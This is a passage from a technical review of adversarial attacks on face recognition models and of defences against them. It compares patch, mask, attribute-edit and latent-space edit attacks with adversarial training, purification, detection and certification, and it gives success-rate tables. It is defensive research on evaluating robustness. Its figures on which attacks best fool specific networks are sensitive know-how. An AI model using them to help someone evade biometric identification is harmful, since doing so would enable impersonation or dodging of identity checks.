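The weak point also varied between networks. A VGGFace network resisted more than 70% of the glasses and sticker attacks but was very vulnerable to masks. On FaceNet, by contrast, DOA cut the success rate of mask attacks from 100% to 24% but helped much less against glasses and stickers. The test used one photograph of each of 100 people, so each percentage point represents one photograph.

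Models that compare embeddings may be harder to protect than these classifiers. Tong and colleagues also attacked undefended VGGFace models without knowing the network or its training data. The glasses succeeded on 23% of photographs when the model was a classifier and 79% when it compared embeddings. For stickers, the figures were 5% and 56%.

*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested DOA on an ArcFace embedding model, using rendered faces with patches covering 8% of the image. DOA lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 79.6% and gave little protection against white-box attacks. With DOA, impersonation succeeded in 90% to 97% of attempts, depending on the attack, compared with 89% to 100% without it. Dodging succeeded in 67% to 96% of attempts with DOA. DOA did much better against two black-box attacks that only query the model, lowering the impersonation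 success rate from 100% to 35% for one and 17% for the other.

This may underrate DOA. The main text describes a training attack with ten steps of 2 levels each, which can move a pixel value at most 20 levels from its starting colour. That is much weaker than the attack Wu and colleagues trained with, although an appendix says the experiment kept their default settings.

FACESEC and the 2025 study both tested patch training, so they don't show how PGD-AT or TRADES would perform against the same patches. The closest evidence for those two methods comes from a test of several kinds of attack, including edits to facial attributes.

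### Edited facial attributes

Jia, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Adv-Attribute*, tried to impersonate people by editing attributes such as a smile, a moustache or pale skin. They paired 100 source faces with 10 target faces in each of two sets of high-quality portraits, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ. They prepared the edits on undefended models, then tested them on a PGD-AT model and a TRADES model. The table gives the share of the 1,000 pairs in each set for which impersonation succeeded, with other attacks for comparison.

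| Attack | PGD-AT, FFHQ | TRADES, FFHQ | PGD-AT, CelebA-HQ | TRADES, CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute edits | 60.80% | 33.50% | 60.40% | 30.10% |
| Older attribute-edit method | 12.30% | 4.00% | 15.30% | 3.80% |
| Makeup | 30.50% | 10.50% | 43.00% | 12.60% |
| Glasses | 24.30% | 16.00% | 24.70% | 12.20% |
| Hat | 17.30% | 10.90% | 14.30% | 13.90% |
| Pixel changes (PGD) | 30.40% | 17.90% | 39.40% | 17.90% |

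The attribute edits succeed 1.5 to 2 times as often as PGD's pixel changes, without changing the image more. In a comparison on undefended models, the edits' mean squared pixel change on FFHQ was 69.6, compared with 75.5 for PGD.

On FFHQ the same edits succeeded less often against three undefended models (32% to 50% of attempts) than against PGD-AT, but the comparison is unfair because the thresholds were set differently. Jia and colleagues set the undefended models' thresholds for a false accept rate of 1%. For the robust models they kept the original cosine thresholds, 0.233 for PGD-AT and 0.637 for TRADES, and did not report the false accept rates. In other tests, adversarially trained models with thresholds near these values accepted 7% to 10% of strangers without an attack.

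The comparison between PGD-AT and TRADES has the same problem. TRADES's higher threshold isn't necessarily stricter, because TRADES seems to draw all embeddings closer together. On FFHQ, the older attribute-edit method succeeded in about 12% of attempts against PGD-AT and about 4% against TRADES, whichever undefended models the attacker used. Many of these successes may be pairs that the models would have accepted without any edit. Excluding them, the newer edits succeed on roughly 55% of the remaining pairs against PGD-AT and 31% against TRADES. TRADES still does better, but a looser threshold would also make PGD-AT easier to attack on those remaining pairs. A fair test would set both models to the same false accept rate.

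These attacks were also black-box, so an attacker with access to the robust models would probably succeed more often. The safest conclusion is that neither method reliably stops attribute edits.

### StyleAT: searching over edits instead of pixels

*StyleAT*, from September 2026, extends the inner maximisation from pixel changes to meaningful edits. It uses an image generator G that can reproduce a photograph from a list of numbers, called its latent code. The search looks for the most harmful small change to that code:

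max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ β of the loss on f( G(l + δ) )

Here l is the photograph's latent code, δ is the change to it, and β now limits the size of that change. A small δ can age the face, turn the head or alter the lighting. Many pixels then change by far more than 8 levels, but the result still looks like a natural photograph.

The model minimises a weighted sum of three triplet losses:

- **The clean loss** uses unaltered photographs, to preserve ordinary accuracy.
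- **The semantic loss** uses edited faces, to build resistance to meaningful changes.
- **The pixel loss** adds pixel perturbations of up to 24 levels to the edited faces, because some editing attacks also hide pixel noise in the image.

The weights add up to one. The best ones were 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2 for a ResNet, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for another network, RepVGG.

The search has to be fast enough to run throughout training. DiffPrivate, a strong earlier editing attack, takes about 79 seconds per image. StyleAT trains on 52,269 pairs of photographs from MS-Celeb-1M, each pair showing one person, so running DiffPrivate once on one photograph from each pair would take 48 days on a single GPU. StyleAT's attack, BoundStyle, takes about 8 seconds for 30 steps, and training uses only three steps. Three steps lower an undefended ResNet's accuracy from 99.1% to 51.2%, and 30 steps lower it to 39.5%.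 Fine-tuning each network still took about four days on eight GPUs, after roughly nine GPU-days of preparing the generator and the latent codes.

The tests covered only dodging, on 216 same-person pairs from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face. Thresholds were set for a false accept rate of 1%. The table shows how many LFW pairs the ResNet still accepted under white-box attack. The last column comes from a study in which 181 people judged similar pairs from both datasets.

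| Attack and budget | Undefended | DOA | StyleAT | Human viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle, 1 | 93.5% | 94.9% | 97.7% | 64.8% |
| BoundStyle, 2 | 70.8% | 69.4% | 84.3% | 48.2% |
| BoundStyle, 3 | 39.5% | 35.4% | 50.7% | 33.2% |
| DiffPrivate, 4 | 71.8% | 85.6% | 86.6% | 54.9% |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 33.8% | 42.6% | 47.2% | 47.0% |

StyleAT's introduction reports gains in robust accuracy of up to 28.6 points against BoundStyle and up to 46.3 points against DiffPrivate, which the training did not use. Other defences gain at most 6.0 points against BoundStyle. The results section gives larger maximums for StyleAT, 33.3 and 50.9 points. These gains apply when the attacker prepares the edits on the undefended model. If the attacker has the defended model, the largest gains are 15.3 points against BoundStyle and 20.9 against DiffPrivate. On VGG-Face, the gains are mostly smaller and the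 confidence intervals overlap.

DiffPrivate also partly resembles the attacks StyleAT trains against, because its edits contain hidden pixel noise. At DiffPrivate's largest budget, StyleAT raises the ResNet's accuracy from 33.8% to 47.2%. Without the pixel loss, accuracy reaches only 38.0%, so about two thirds of the gain comes from pixel training. Against BoundStyle, the pixel loss raises or lowers accuracy by at most about one percentage point. This is the most direct evidence on faces that pixel training does little against purely semantic edits.

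The ResNet accepted 215 of 216 clean LFW pairs, one more than before. But StyleAT's tests don't cover impersonation, so they don't show whether the model now accepts too many edited faces.

In the human study, viewers recognised about 85% of the unaltered same-person pairs but only 33.2% of those with the largest BoundStyle edits, and StyleAT trains with that edit budget. A pixel change of 8 levels leaves no doubt about who is in the photograph, but a large edit can make the person look like someone else. Training the model to match the edited face to the original person could help an impostor who resembles the edited face.

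### Can training keep adding attacks?

A trainer could combine K kinds of attack by using whichever does the most harm to each image:

min over ω of the average over images of [ max over k of max over η in S_k of L ]

With nine steps for each of K kinds of attack, this takes 9K + 1 gradients per batch, or 28 for three kinds, compared with 10 for PGD-AT. StyleAT's weighted sum is another option, but it lets a model lower its total loss by improving against one attack while getting worse against another. The trainer also has to find new loss weights for each network, and each training run takes days.

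Training against one attack can increase vulnerability to another. In StyleAT's tests, DOA raised the ResNet's accuracy under DiffPrivate by up to 13.8 points on LFW, but lowered RepVGG's accuracy under the strongest BoundStyle attack by 6.0 points.

Some protection carries over to attacks left out of training. Training on rectangles helped against glasses, and StyleAT's semantic loss gave some protection against DiffPrivate. A trainer therefore doesn't need a separate loss for every new attack, but may need one for every new family of attacks. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists accessories, stickers, makeup, infrared light and visible light among the means of attack. An attacker needs only one that the training left out, so adding attacks to the training is unlikely to be enough on its own.

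### Purification, detection and certification

Purification is meant to remove the attack before the image reaches the recognition model. Yang, Wu and colleagues tested two such defences, SAC and PatchZero, which find and cover patches. They also tested their own method, REIN-EAD, which moves the camera to collect more views of the face. The table gives attack success rates for a standard white-box attack and for the strongest attack designed to defeat each defence.

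| Defence | Impersonation, standard | Impersonation, strongest | Dodging, standard | Dodging, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DOA | 95.5% | 96.6% | 75.3% | 95.5% |
| SAC, trained on attacks | 3.2% | 51.7% | 78.8% | 85.9% |
| PatchZero, trained on attacks | 3.1% | 99.0% | 6.1% | 98.0% |
| REIN-EAD | 2.1% | 7.4% | 1.0% | 14.4% |

PatchZero stops almost all standard attacks but almost none designed to defeat it. SAC stops most standard impersonation but little dodging. It sometimes covers the eyes and nose along with the patch, which helps a dodging attacker avoid recognition. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023) address this in *RADAP* by training the recognition model on faces with randomly shaped gaps, so that it can still recognise a partly covered face. They report higher clean accuracy than that of the undefended model.

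REIN-EAD has the best results in the table, but it needs a camera that can see the face from several angles, so it can't protect a system that receives a single uploaded photograph. Yang, Wu and colleagues didn't have enough computer memory to attack its 16-step process end to end, so a stronger attack may exist.

Purification helps against semantic edits only in some cases. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and reconstructs it with a diffusion model, raised accuracy by up to 36.6 points against DiffPrivate but lowered it by up to 6.0 points against BoundStyle. The attacker in these tests did not know about the defence.

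A detector can reject suspicious images, but it can't identify the people in them. *StyleAT* points out that many edits, such as beauty filters, are harmless, so rejecting every edited photograph would turn away legitimate users. Detectors also tend to miss images from unfamiliar generators, and an attacker with white-box access can evade them. Detectors are still useful in front of a robust model because the attacker then has to evade both.

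Certification proves that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, so new attacks within that limit cannot defeat it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues find that it has seen little use in face recognition, possibly because the models are complex and the images have so many values. The limit also has to fit the attack. If every value in an eyeglass frame covering 6.5% of a 112 by 112 crop moves by half the brightness range, the l2 norm of the change is 0.5 × √(0.065 × 37,632) = 24.7, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Changing every value in the crop by 8 levels gives a norm of only 6.1, so a guarantee that just covers such changes does not cover the glasses. Guarantees designed for patches exist for image classifiers, but Liu, Shen and colleagues note that two leading methods struggle with larger patches.
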